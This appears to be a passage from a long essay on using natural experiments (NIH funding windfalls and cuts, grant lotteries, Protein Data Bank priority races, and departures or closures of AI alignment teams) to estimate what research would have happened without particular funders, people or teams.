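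- cell signalling: $4 million − $5 million = −$1 million;
- tumour physiology: $6 million − $5 million = +$1 million.

The actual calculation covers the 25 applications on each side of an institute's payline and adjusts for their average scores and ranks. The windfalls then serve as an instrument for an area's total funding. An area's windfall in one year did not predict its funding in the year before or after, or how much it received for applications further from the payline, which suggests that the windfalls were a matter of luck.

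An additional $10 million for an area led to an estimated 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two to three grants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 5.3, so the effect could be close to zero. An ordinary regression with the same controls gives 3.6, with a narrower interval of 2.0 to 5.2, but it relies on funding differences that may reflect how promising an area was.

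The study counts patents that cite research similar to the area's NIH-funded papers, using the same PubMed similarity measure that defined the subfields of star scientists. A patent can therefore count even if it cites no NIH-funded paper. This lets the study test whether public money displaced private research. If NIH-funded scientists had only done work that companies would otherwise have paid for, patents citing NIH-funded research would have increased, but the area's total would not. The estimated increase was 2.3 patents citing NIH-funded research and 2.7 patents overall, which gives no sign that this happened, though both estimates are too imprecise to rule out some displacement.

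Measuring a whole area captures effects that a study of applicants misses. If a losing applicant takes foundation money from a colleague in the same area, the area's total includes the colleague's loss. The total also includes the gains of companies that read the winner's papers or hire the winner's students. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate covers only the applicants' own publications.

Some of the benefits reach other disease areas too. With the windfall instrument, an extra $10 million led to 2.2 more patents related mainly to other diseases and 1.4 related mainly to the disease the money was meant for. The study concludes that more than half of the resulting patents were for other diseases. The ordinary regression gives 2.3 for other diseases and 2.7 for the intended one, so "about half" is a safer summary.

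Areas compete for a fixed budget, so a windfall for one leaves less for the others. If companies moved their research from unlucky areas to lucky ones, the move would appear in the estimate as a gain. Azoulay and colleagues looked for lower private investment in other areas and found no evidence of it. The instrument captures only unexpected money for proposals that scientists had already written, so the estimate leaves out any benefit from scientists who might enter an area if its budget grew predictably.

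The study also puts a rough value on these patents. An extra $10 million led to 0.054 more patents on approved drugs. A typical drug had about eight patents and lifetime sales of $3.47 billion, so if each patent contributed equally, the money generated about $23 million in sales. Sales are neither profits nor improvements in health, and the study does not give a rate of return.

### Would half of new drugs not exist?

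The windfalls changed the NIH's spending only slightly. In 2025, the Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by about 40%, which would have removed many grants well above the old payline. Azoulay told the trade publication Fierce Biotech, in *'Alternative history' of the NIH*, that his team's earlier work concerned "small changes at the margin" and could not show what a cut that large would do.

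Azoulay, Li and Sampat, joined by the economist Matt Clancy, therefore tried a different method in the journal *Science*. Clancy explains in *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?* that they used review scores to identify the grants between 1980 and 2007 that a 40% smaller budget would not have covered. They called these grants "at risk" and looked for links to drugs approved in this century. The table gives the counts reported in the Good Science Project's *What if NIH Had Been 40% Smaller?* (2025).

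| Link to the NIH in a drug's patents | Drugs (of 557) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges any NIH grant | 40 | 7% |
| Acknowledges an at-risk grant | 14 | 3% |
| Cites any NIH-funded research | 331 | 59% |
| Cites at-risk research | 286 | 51% |
| At-risk research makes up at least a quarter of a patent's citations | 65 | 12% |

The 51% figure attracted the most attention, but it does not mean that half of these drugs would not exist without the cited research. MIT News' *How federal research support has helped create life-changing medicines* quotes the paper's caution that a citation does not necessarily mean the drug "could never have been developed in its absence." Fierce Biotech gives 59%, which is the share linked to any NIH-funded research.

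Simple arithmetic shows how little a single citation can establish. Suppose that 40% of NIH-funded papers came from at-risk grants, and that a drug's patents cited four NIH-funded papers chosen at random. The chance of citing at least one at-risk paper would be

1 − 0.6⁴ ≈ 87%.

Among drugs whose patents cite any NIH-funded research, the actual share is 286 out of 331, or 86%. The 51% may therefore mainly reflect how many papers drug patents cite. A random 40% of grants might be linked to about as many drugs. The 12% is less vulnerable to this problem, although a patent can cite many at-risk papers without depending on any of them.

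A drug would have been lost only if the scientists had found no other funding, nobody else had made the same discovery in time, and the company had needed that discovery. Jacob and Lefgren's results cast doubt on the first condition when a single grant is rejected. They are less relevant to a 40% cut, since far more scientists would have been competing for the same foundation money. The method also assumes that, with less money, the NIH would have dropped its lowest-ranked grants, but it might have made every grant smaller instead.

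The paper's main example is the leukaemia drug Gleevec. Its developer, Brian Druker, told Fierce Biotech that the work would have been impossible without earlier NIH-funded research, and listed the discovery of oncogenes, gene cloning and several other advances. His account is good evidence that Gleevec needed NIH-funded research as a whole, but weaker evidence that it needed the particular grants that a smaller budget would have eliminated.

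The counts may also be too low. They cover only small-molecule drugs, which leaves out vaccines, gene therapies and medical devices. They also omit grants awarded after 2007 and research that influenced a drug through an intermediate discovery, and they don't account for scientists who would never have had a career with less NIH money. Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that people should take the analysis seriously "even if they don't take it literally".

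According to Times Higher Education's *'Alternative history' shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH*, drugs linked to at-risk research were no less valuable than others. This is some reason to doubt that a large cut would remove only unimportant research. But most of these drugs could also be linked to grants that a smaller NIH would still have funded, so their value is weak evidence of the value of the at-risk grants themselves.

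Other methods suggest losses that fall between 12% and 51%. The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses budgets for the American Congress, modelled a permanent 10% cut, assuming it would fall on external preclinical research (Clinical Leader, 2026). It estimated that this would lead to 4.5% fewer new drugs, or about two a year, according to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank. Multiplying by four gives an 18% loss for a 40% cut. The windfall study implies that 1% less money for an area leads to about 0.44% fewer related patents, so a 40% cut would mean about 17% fewer. The two figures may agree only by coincidence. Both extrapolate from small changes to a very large one, and a large cut could do more damage per dollar if it closed whole laboratories.

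### Grants awarded by lottery

A few funders choose partly at random, which removes the need to argue that winners and losers are alike. The Health Research Council of New Zealand began doing this in 2013. Reviewers draw up a shortlist, and a lottery decides who on it gets the money. Barnett, Blakely and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, followed 88 shortlisted researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 0.95 times as many papers as losers (95% interval 0.67 to 1.39) and received 1.06 times as many citations (0.79 to 1.43).

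The trial's result for publications is compatible with a loss of a third, a gain of more than a third, or the 7% gain that Jacob and Lefgren found, so it does not show that the grants were useless. If publication counts in other lotteries varied as much, a study would need roughly 5,000 researchers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 7% effect.

A lottery can provide evidence about a wider range of applicants than a cutoff can, because it covers everyone on the shortlist, not only those near the cutoff. It still excludes applicants whom reviewers rejected at the first stage. Losing applicants can also seek other funding, so, as with a cutoff, comparing them with winners measures the effect of winning one particular grant rather than of having any funding.

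The British Academy runs a larger lottery, which awards about 500 grants a year, according to a column on the Scottish Community Alliance's website. Several years of winners and losers could provide a large enough sample, but each grant is worth at most £10,000, which may be too little to change what most recipients publish.

The Austrian Science Fund uses a lottery in its 1000 Ideas programme for risky research, which awards €50,000 to €175,000 for up to two years. Vingre's *Funding high-risk research* describes an evaluation that compared the programme with the fund's conventional grants. Under 1000 Ideas, applicants' past citations mattered less for who won, and the citations of the resulting papers varied more. About a quarter of the winners reported that their projects had failed to meet their original aims.

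Unlike the New Zealand trial, this comparison concerns how a programme with a lottery differs from one without, and nobody assigned applicants to the two programmes at random. 1000 Ideas also calls for risky proposals and hides applicants' names from reviewers, either of which could explain the wider spread of citations. To isolate the effect of the lottery, a funder would have to run two versions of the same programme, with and without a lottery. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) examines whether such trials are feasible.

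### The American grant terminations of 2025

In 2025, the NIH abruptly terminated 2,291 grants and withdrew $2.45 billion in funding, according to *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups* (Oliveira, Huang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers also identified 1,534 grants that the agency froze between February and August, according to CIDRAP's *Women, early-career investigators hit hardest by 2025 NIH grant cuts* (2026).

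The terminations are promising as a natural experiment because few researchers could have planned for them, but they were not random. The education news site Higher Ed Dive reports that they began after a presidential directive against diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. Researchers who study health differences between ethnic groups, for example, were probably more exposed than those who study protein folding. If the same political change also made it harder to recruit participants, publish or find other funding in the targeted subjects, a simple comparison would wrongly attribute those effects to the lost grants as well.

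Early studies of the terminations have focused on who lost money. Oliveira and colleagues found that the cuts fell disproportionately on women and early-career researchers. *Effect of the 2025 National Institutes of Health grants disruption* follows 80,976 active awards, but it measures investigators' risk of having a grant disrupted, not what they went on to produce. These results would help build a comparison group, because publication trends would have differed between early-career and senior researchers even without the terminations.

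Unaffected researchers will be hard to find. According to a *Washington Post* analysis published by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the NIH awarded less than half as many competitive grants in the six months to March 2026 as in the same period a year earlier. Researchers who kept their grants in 2025 may therefore have failed to win the next one, and comparing against them would understate the harm. The Brennan Center notes that courts blocked many of the administration's changes to science policy, so it is also unclear exactly who lost funding and for how long.

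The terminations also measure something different from the payline studies. The terminated grants were worth nearly $5.1 billion in total, and researchers had apparently received about half the money before the NIH withdrew the rest. Some had bought equipment and trained staff, and many would have had papers in progress. Stopping a half-finished project might waste much of the money already spent, or little of it if most of the results were in. Neither outcome would show what would have happened if the researchers had never received the grants.

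Court orders might eventually provide a cleaner comparison. If a judge restored grants only at institutions that had joined a lawsuit, economists could compare researchers there with researchers elsewhere who had lost grants on the same subjects. They would have to check that research at the institutions that sued was not already following a different trend, and that those institutions had not covered the missing salaries themselves. Effects on publications could appear within a few years, but Azoulay told Fierce Biotech that he expects today's cuts to begin affecting medicines in roughly 15 years.

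## Near-simultaneous discoveries and how long a replacement would have taken

Studies of deaths, migration and grants mostly estimate how much research gets done. For a single discovery, the difference its discoverers made depends on the replacement time, which is how much later it would have appeared without them. This delay is usually impossible to observe, because other teams have little reason to look for a result that is already published. The exception is when a second team had almost finished the same work.

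### Races in the Protein Data Bank

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, usually by crystallizing a protein and recording how the crystals scatter X-rays. Two teams working on the same protein are looking for the same answer, which makes rivals easier to identify than in most fields. Journals require authors to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the deposit date but keeps the structure secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year.

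Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used these dates to find races. They count a team as beaten if a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public after the team had deposited its own structure but before the team's became public. The losing team had therefore finished without seeing the winner's structure, and would probably have been first without the winner.

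In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure first, on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June, with a paper in *Science*, and Leiden's followed two months later in the *Journal of Molecular Biology*. The Leiden team wrote that the two structures were essentially identical in how the proteins fitted together.

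Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects. Many of the other projects revisited proteins whose structure scientists already knew. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein kept only the first structure of each protein, and about 8% of those from ordinary laboratories came from a race. Because the archive releases every deposit within a year, these structures would have become public in that time even without the winner.

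### What coming second costs

| Outcome | Winners | Effect of being beaten |
|---|---|---|
| Published a paper | 88% | −2.6 percentage points |
| Published in a top-ten journal | 32% | −6.2 percentage points |
| Paper in the most-cited 10% | 15% | −3.6 percentage points |
| Citations in five years | 29 | −21% |

The losers' papers also appeared in journals with impact factors 0.19 standard deviations lower. The 21% is approximate because it comes from a formula similar to log(1 + citations), which has the problems Chen and Roth identified. When both papers appeared in ranked journals, the citation loss was about 16%, and it shrank to 4% after adjusting for the journal. Most of the penalty therefore seems to arise because leading journals reject results that are no longer new.

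Who finished first was not quite random. About 28% of winners came from a top-50 university, compared with 22% of losers, and the winners' earlier records predicted about 6% more citations. But adjusting for such differences hardly changed the estimates, and the winners' and losers' structures were about equally good.

On these figures, the winner gets 56% of the pair's citations and the loser 44%. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed expected a much larger gap, with the losing paper receiving 59% fewer citations than the winning one.

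The split of citations depends on the teams' reputations as well as on which team was first. When a team with a strong record beat a team with a weaker one, it received 65% of the citations, but when the weaker team won, it received only 46%.

### Haste and quality

Competition can also affect the quality of a result. *Race to the Bottom* uses objective measures of quality, such as how finely the X-ray data resolve a protein's structure. Hill and Stein predicted each protein's citations from features that scientists knew in advance, such as its species and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising proteins were about 60% more likely to be in a race. Teams finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those structures was 0.7 standard deviations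 lower.

Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve, so Hill and Stein also looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many kinds of protein as possible and published papers on only about a fifth of their structures. In these groups, quality also fell as a protein's promise rose, but less steeply. The difference implies that competition lowered the quality of the promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, since the mapping groups may have felt some competition themselves.

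They also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same project said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. The first group also planned slightly fewer checks. Researchers in other fields gave broadly similar answers.

Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The net cost of racing is lower, because other scientists benefited from having the first structures sooner.

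### Idea twins

Few fields have an archive like the Protein Data Bank, but Michaël Bikard, a professor of strategy at the business school INSEAD, proposed a more general method in *Idea Twins* (2020). When later authors repeatedly cite the same two papers side by side in the same brackets, they are probably crediting both teams with the same discovery. Bikard used this pattern to find 10,927 pairs of papers in the biomedical literature. INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* lists four measures of how alike two papers are, which researchers can use to apply a stricter or looser standard: how often authors cite them together, how similar their text is, how many months apart they appeared, and whether a journal printed them back to back.

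Economists have mainly used such pairs to study what happens after a discovery. This resembles research on human twins. If the discovery is the same, differences in its later use may come from its surroundings. Bikard, Teodoridis and Vakili (2018), in *When Collaboration Bridges Institutions*, compared academics who had an industrial partner when they made a discovery to academics who made the same discovery without one. Those with a partner went on to publish more papers and file fewer patents in that line of research. Bikard and Marx, in *The Location of Academic Institutions and Knowledge Flow to Industry*, found that company inventors tend to overlook academic discoveries made far from centres of commercial research in the same field. Marx and Hsu (2022), in *Revisiting the Entrepreneurial Commercialization of Academic Science*, used about 20,000 twin papers to study which discoveries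 lead to startups.

These comparisons hold the discovery constant but not the researchers. Academics who work with companies may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect how much they publish.

### A rival four months behind

Each pair also provides evidence about replacement time, because the second team's publication date is roughly when the result would have appeared without the first team. In the late races in the Protein Data Bank, the loser's structure became public an average of 0.36 years (a little over four months) after the winner's.

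An invented example shows what this implies. A team publishes a result that other scientists use 100 times a year, and a rival team publishes the same result four months later. Without the first team, scientists would have had to wait four months, so its contribution is

100 uses a year × 4/12 of a year ≈ 33 uses.

If scientists use the result for ten years, that is 33 uses out of 1,000. But if the two papers split 1,000 citations in the proportions Hill and Stein found, the first would receive 560.

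The calculation assumes that the rival's version is equally useful, that a use is worth the same whenever it happens, and that the rate of use is constant from the start. If use instead builds up slowly because scientists need time to learn about the result, a four-month delay postpones all the later growth. But few scientists would notice the delay if they are waiting for some other technology before they can use the result. The calculation also leaves out what the first team would have done with its time if it had not worked on this result.

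The most important assumption is that the rival would have finished on the same date without the first team. That is plausible in the late races, where the losers had finished before the winner's structure became public, but less so when rivals know about each other. The public genome project sped up after Celera entered, so its finishing date is weak evidence of when it would have finished otherwise. In the survey experiment, a likely rival shortened a project by six months. If the second team in the example had finished six months sooner only because it knew about the first, the true replacement time would be ten months and the first team's contribution would be about 83 uses.

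The delay is harder to interpret when a team loses at an earlier stage. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected X-ray data but had not deposited a structure when a rival's appeared. Those that carried on released their structures an average of 2.13 years later. Many had slowed down to add further structures or to study what the protein does, so they could probably have produced the basic result sooner. But they were also more likely to use a technique that takes a known structure as a template, and the winner's structure would have made that easier. The 2.13 years could therefore be longer or shorter than the true replacement time.

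The separate contributions of two rival teams also don't add up to their joint contribution. Suppose that, in the example, a third team would have needed five years. Removing only the first team would mean 33 fewer uses and removing only the second would make no difference, but removing both would mean 500 fewer.

### Results with no visible rival

The four-month average describes only close races. To count as a race, the loser must have deposited a structure before the winner's came out. The archive releases deposits within a year, so the gap cannot be longer than that. Most results have no such rival on record, though someone may still have been close to the same result.

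Rival teams that give up before depositing a structure never appear in the Protein Data Bank. Bikard's method misses even more rivals, because it requires both teams to publish and both papers to be cited. When a rival is missing from the data, the result looks harder to replace than it was.

Other rivals never start, or stop very early. The sociologist Robert Merton argued that most discoveries made by only one person or team would have been made by somebody else otherwise. According to the historian John Hedley Brooke, Merton's evidence included how much scientists worry about priority. However, this worry is weak evidence if scientists overestimate their chance of being beaten. Hill and Stein's respondents put the chance of being beaten between submission and publication at 27%, when the actual figure was about 3%.

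Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, tried to estimate replacement time from how often scientists get beaten. A 1966 survey of academics and an earlier version of Hill and Stein's work both suggest a risk of 2 to 3% per project. If a project takes a year, and the chance that somebody else publishes the result stays the same every year, then

chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years = (1 − yearly chance)²⁰.

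The table gives Clancy's results, along with the median wait that the same formula implies.

| Yearly chance that somebody else publishes the result | Chance that nobody does within 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

Clancy suggests that a figure of about 10% may apply to important results, because more people pursue them. In the Protein Data Bank, papers from races received about 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other papers. If Clancy is right, the results most at risk of a long delay are those whose importance nobody recognised in advance.

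These waits may be overestimates, even for ordinary results, because Hill and Stein's 3% covers only the few months between deposit and release. If that period lasts four months, the yearly chance is about 8%, and the chance that nobody publishes the result within 20 years falls to about 17%.

The chance that someone else finds a missed result may not stay constant. It could rise as new methods make the result easier to find, or fall as researchers move on to other problems. Rivals may also cluster around the same date because a new technique has just made a problem solvable, and the chance of discovery in those months would then be a poor guide to later years. Isolated communities provide some evidence that long waits occur, since Soviet mathematicians had already done a lot of work on the kind of problem that stumped Persi Diaconis. I would trust the formula to show that replacement times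 vary enormously, but not to estimate the wait for any particular result.

### The earlier work that both teams used

Rival teams often finish at about the same time because they started from the same knowledge. Bikard notes that the scientific frontier varies little even between distant places, so people far apart can have the same idea. In structural biology, two teams may use the same X-ray facilities and the same earlier structure as a template. The mapping groups deposited nearly 15,000 structures, which made many later ones easier to solve.

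Comparing two teams in a race does not measure the value of this shared work, because both teams had it. Suppose both teams in the invented example relied on a method that a third laboratory had published years earlier, and each would have needed three more years without it. By the same calculation, the method contributed 300 uses through this one result, about nine times as much as the winning team did.

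The same problem would arise if the winners had developed the method themselves. Their contribution to the final step would still be 33 uses, but without any of their work, the rival would have finished three years later than it did. The replacement time would then be three years and four months, and their total contribution about 333 uses. Estimating the method's value would require a case in which only some teams could use it, as with the agreements that opened access to only some kinds of engineered mice.

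## Departures and closures of alignment teams as natural experiments

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as their developers intend, including systems that may become more capable than their developers. It covers training methods, tests for deceptive or dangerous behaviour, and interpretability, which means working out what a model is doing from its internal calculations.

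Alignment researchers, their funders and their critics often disagree about what would have happened without a particular person or group, and they mostly argue from history and plausibility rather than from comparisons. The debate over interpretability is typical. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attributes a recent surge of interest in one branch of interpretability to the leaders of the AI company Anthropic and to associated funders, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Sceptics reply that AI companies would have studied how their models work anyway, because customers and regulators dislike systems that nobody can explain. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) note in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* that many jurisdictions are considering rules that would require explainable decisions. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) found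 in *AI safety* that research on AI safety had grown significantly since 2015, well before Anthropic existed, and already listed explainability among the field's open problems.

These facts don't settle the question. Interest that was growing in 2020 might have levelled off without Anthropic, and companies may take up interpretability partly because they employ people who worry about alignment.

A similar dispute concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Alignment researchers did much of the early work on this method. *What just happened?*, an essay by a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that it was important to the success of ChatGPT and so sped up the race to build more powerful AI. Paul Christiano, one of the method's pioneers, thinks that ChatGPT would have had much the same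 effect if OpenAI had simply trained it on examples of good dialogue. In response, the essay cites an OpenAI experiment in which raters preferred a model trained with human feedback to one over 100 times larger. This result is evidence that the method worked, but it doesn't help estimate how soon somebody else would have used it.

The essay also points out that the most likely replacements for one company's alignment researchers were alignment researchers at another company, who could also say that someone else would do the work if they didn't. Removing one team might therefore have changed little, while removing the whole community might have changed a lot. The essay warns that people inside AI companies had strong motives to imagine counterfactuals that made their work look good.

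No quasi-experimental study of an alignment group seems to exist, and the closest studies address other questions. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) uses difference-in-differences to compare the citation ranks of AI researchers who moved from universities to industry with those of similar researchers who stayed. It measures the effect on the researchers who moved, not on the colleagues they left behind. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which software vendors used an AI model to search their own code for security flaws. Outside researchers then found fewer flaws in that code, but their total output did not fall, because they moved to other code. A study of a single alignment topic could likewise miss researchers moving to other topics.

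### The founding of Anthropic

The departures that led to Anthropic resemble a star scientist's death in one respect, because OpenAI lost several prominent researchers at about the same time. OpenAI (2020) announced on 29 December that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving with "a handful of" colleagues for a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. Participants in an online discussion, *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*, named 11 others who left around then, including the interpretability researcher Chris Olah. Most of them went to Anthropic. The following May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million, and listed interpretability and learning from human preferences among the subjects its team had worked on before.

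OpenAI's announcement mentions no disagreement. The Decoder reports that Amodei has since said he left because he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, not because of technical disagreements. According to Business Today (2026), he told Bloomberg in June 2026 that there was no point in arguing with people he didn't trust and whose vision he didn't share. To Vima adds that the founders were also competing for power and credit. People often simplify their motives years later, but in all of these accounts the group chose to leave because of how OpenAI was being run. If OpenAI was already moving away from the research they valued, some of the later change in its alignment work would have happened even if they had stayed.

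Within a few months, Christiano also left OpenAI, Jan Leike arrived from DeepMind to lead alignment research, and the company reorganised research, product and safety work under a single executive. It had also just launched its first commercial product. A before-and-after comparison of OpenAI's alignment papers would combine the effects of all these events.

The effect on alignment research as a whole is even harder to estimate, because the founders kept working. They raised money, hired people and started a second large research programme. In that respect, their move resembles the arrival of the émigré chemists in America more than a scientist's death. The relevant counterfactual is what the founders and the people they later hired would have done if Anthropic had never existed.

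### The end of the Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and publicly pledged 20% of its computing power to it. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Leike and the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, announced they were leaving. On 17 May, Fortune (2024) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved the team and would fold its work into wider research. According to Lawfare, the team ended almost as soon as its leaders left.

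Of the events considered here, this one was the closest to unexpected, at least for the team's junior members and outside coauthors. They had not chosen the leaders' resignations, and few could have planned for the team to disappear within days. A study of these people would partly resemble studies of scientists whose star coauthor died.

The closure of OpenAI's Superalignment team would have a serious weakness as a natural experiment, because the team's research may already have been slowing down for a reason that also led to the closure. When Jan Leike resigned, he wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and struggling to get enough computing power. Fortune connects the resignations to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. An economist could treat November as the start of the event, but the team had existed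 for only four months by then, too short a period to establish a trend. Following each member's own papers back to before 2023 would partly solve this problem.

When the team closed, its members also lost several things at once: their leaders, their claim on a large share of computing power, and the organisation that had brought them together. Some left OpenAI and others stayed in new roles. A study of the closure could at best estimate the joint effect of these changes, not what Leike or Sutskever contributed individually.

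### Resignations and reorganisations in 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, writing that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (MPR News, 2026) reported the resignation the next day. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon is leaving the industry altogether, so no rival company gains him, and his resignation is more like a death than the earlier departures were. But he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model, not on alignment. Any effect on alignment would come mainly through public attention or other researchers' decisions, so counting his former coauthors' papers would miss it.

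The resignation also shows why it is hard to match researchers who leave with researchers who stay. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger but stayed in his job. Two researchers may have the same experience, publications and opinion of the risk but differ in whatever makes one of them resign, and that difference may also affect what they would have gone on to produce.

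Sometimes it is unclear whether a team was closed. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July 2026, which OpenAI denied. The team had assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) explains that both sides agree that senior staff in several teams are now responsible for particular risks, and that nobody appears to have lost a job. An economist could treat this as a closure or as a change of reporting lines, and the estimated effect on research might depend on the choice. OpenAI had also merged its safety work back into research in July, and its head of safety left at the same time.

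OpenAI has had so many of these changes that each one complicates the study of the next. The years after the 2020 departures are also the baseline for the Superalignment closure, and the years after that closure are the baseline for the 2026 reorganisation. If the effects of one event take four years to appear, as they did for some coauthors of star scientists, no period is stable enough to serve as a baseline.

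### Why a departure is not a death

Unlike scientists who die suddenly, alignment researchers usually leave for a reason, and that reason may itself affect how much their team publishes. Suppose a team that publishes 10 papers a year loses half its computing power and would have published 7 the next year even with its leader. The leader resigns in protest, and the team publishes 5. If comparison teams stay at 10, the difference-in-differences estimate of the resignation's effect is a loss of 5 papers, although the resignation caused a loss of only 2. An event study would not reveal the mistake if the computing cut and the resignation happened in the same year.

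The person who leaves also usually continues to do research, perhaps at an organisation in the comparison group. Suppose teams A and B each publish 10 papers a year, and a researcher who writes 4 of A's papers moves to B and continues as before. A falls to 6 and B rises to 14. The estimate is

(6 − 10) − (14 − 10) = −8.

Team A has lost 4 papers, but the field has lost none. Leaving B out of the comparison would correct the estimate for A, but when few organisations are similar, it leaves little to compare A with. Anthropic, for example, is one of the few companies that could otherwise serve as a comparison for OpenAI. A departure may also affect other groups, since Transformer describes a field in which researchers often share funders, friends and sometimes homes.

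Changes in what companies publish can be mistaken for changes in the research they do. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish, according to Transformer. One former OpenAI employee recalled that reviews by policy, communications and legal staff were mostly about appearances. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on people trying to publish research about the risks of advanced AI. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found some evidence that AI organisations in general published less research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep fall at Google DeepMind.

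If a team completes the same number of projects but publishes 60% of them instead of 80%, its paper count falls by a quarter. That drop would be far larger than the 8% loss among coauthors of stars who died. A departure can also lower the share of projects published, for example if the person who left used to persuade managers to allow publication. Outside readers would lose access to some of the team's work, but that would not mean the team was doing less research.

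A researcher who moves from a company to a small nonprofit could lose citations without doing worse work. In the data for *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, companies' papers on generative AI had about 78 citations each and universities' papers about 22. Some of this gap may reflect better research or access to better models, but some may come from the attention that a famous company attracts.

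Studying researchers' deaths instead would avoid most of these difficulties, but there are too few. At the rate of sudden deaths in *Superstar Extinction*, a field with 500 leading researchers would have about five in 25 years, and probably fewer if its researchers were younger than the biomedical stars in that study.

### Building a comparison from several teams

No single organisation is a good comparison for OpenAI or Anthropic, so an economist might combine several. Synthetic control does this by choosing a weighted mix of unaffected teams that closely followed the affected team before the event. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. After the event, the mix serves as the estimate of what the affected team would have done:

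effect in a given year = affected team's output − Σ (weight of team j) × (output of team j).

In this invented example, equal weights on teams A and B reproduce the affected team's past exactly.

| Papers published | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year after the event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affected team | 8 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Team A | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Team B | 12 | 13 | 16 | 17 |
| Half A and half B | 8 | 10 | 12 | 13 |

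The estimated effect is 7 − 13, a loss of 6 papers. This assumes that the mix, which followed the affected team in the first three years, would have kept following it without the disruption. Three years of paper counts are weak evidence for this, because with many teams to choose from and only a few years to match, an economist can easily find weights that fit by luck.

To judge whether the gap could be due to chance, the economist repeats the calculation for each comparison team as if the event had happened there. With 19 comparison teams, this gives 20 gaps, including the original. If the event had no effect and was equally likely to happen to any team, the affected team would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest gap. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 0.05, however large the true effect. To reach 0.01, the economist would need 99 comparison teams.

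The field may not have even 19 suitable comparison organisations. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled AI safety papers from a list of 35 labs, which would allow a p-value of 1 in 35 at best. But the list includes organisations that mainly study governance or forecasting, and some too new to have a record before the events being studied. Anthropic did not exist before the 2020 departures, and the British government's AI Security Institute dates from 2023. An economist would also have to exclude any organisation that hired the people who left.

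### How large an effect one team could reveal

Even with a perfect comparison, the small number of papers would make the estimate imprecise. Suppose a team averages 10 papers a year and an economist counts its papers for four years after a departure. Without the departure, it would publish 40 papers on average. If papers appear independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average, in this case √40, or about 6.3 papers.

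For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard deviations. (This is 1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance.) The smallest change that the study could reliably detect is therefore

2.8 × 6.3 ÷ 40 ≈ 44%.

With several teams of the same size, each with its own departure, the smallest detectable loss is 2.8 ÷ √(40 × number of teams). Detecting an 8% loss, like that among coauthors of star scientists, would take about 31 teams.

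The last column of the table shows what happens if papers tend to appear in batches, so that the variance is three times as large as a Poisson distribution implies.

| Affected teams | Smallest detectable change | If papers appear in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 77% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% |
| 10 | 14% | 24% |
| 31 | 8% | 14% |

Ten papers a year is a realistic figure for one company. Delaney and colleagues found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024, or about 10 per company a year. The number of alignment papers may be lower, since this category is broader than alignment. An error in their code initially led them to leave out some relevant papers, and with counts this small, a few missing papers could change a result.

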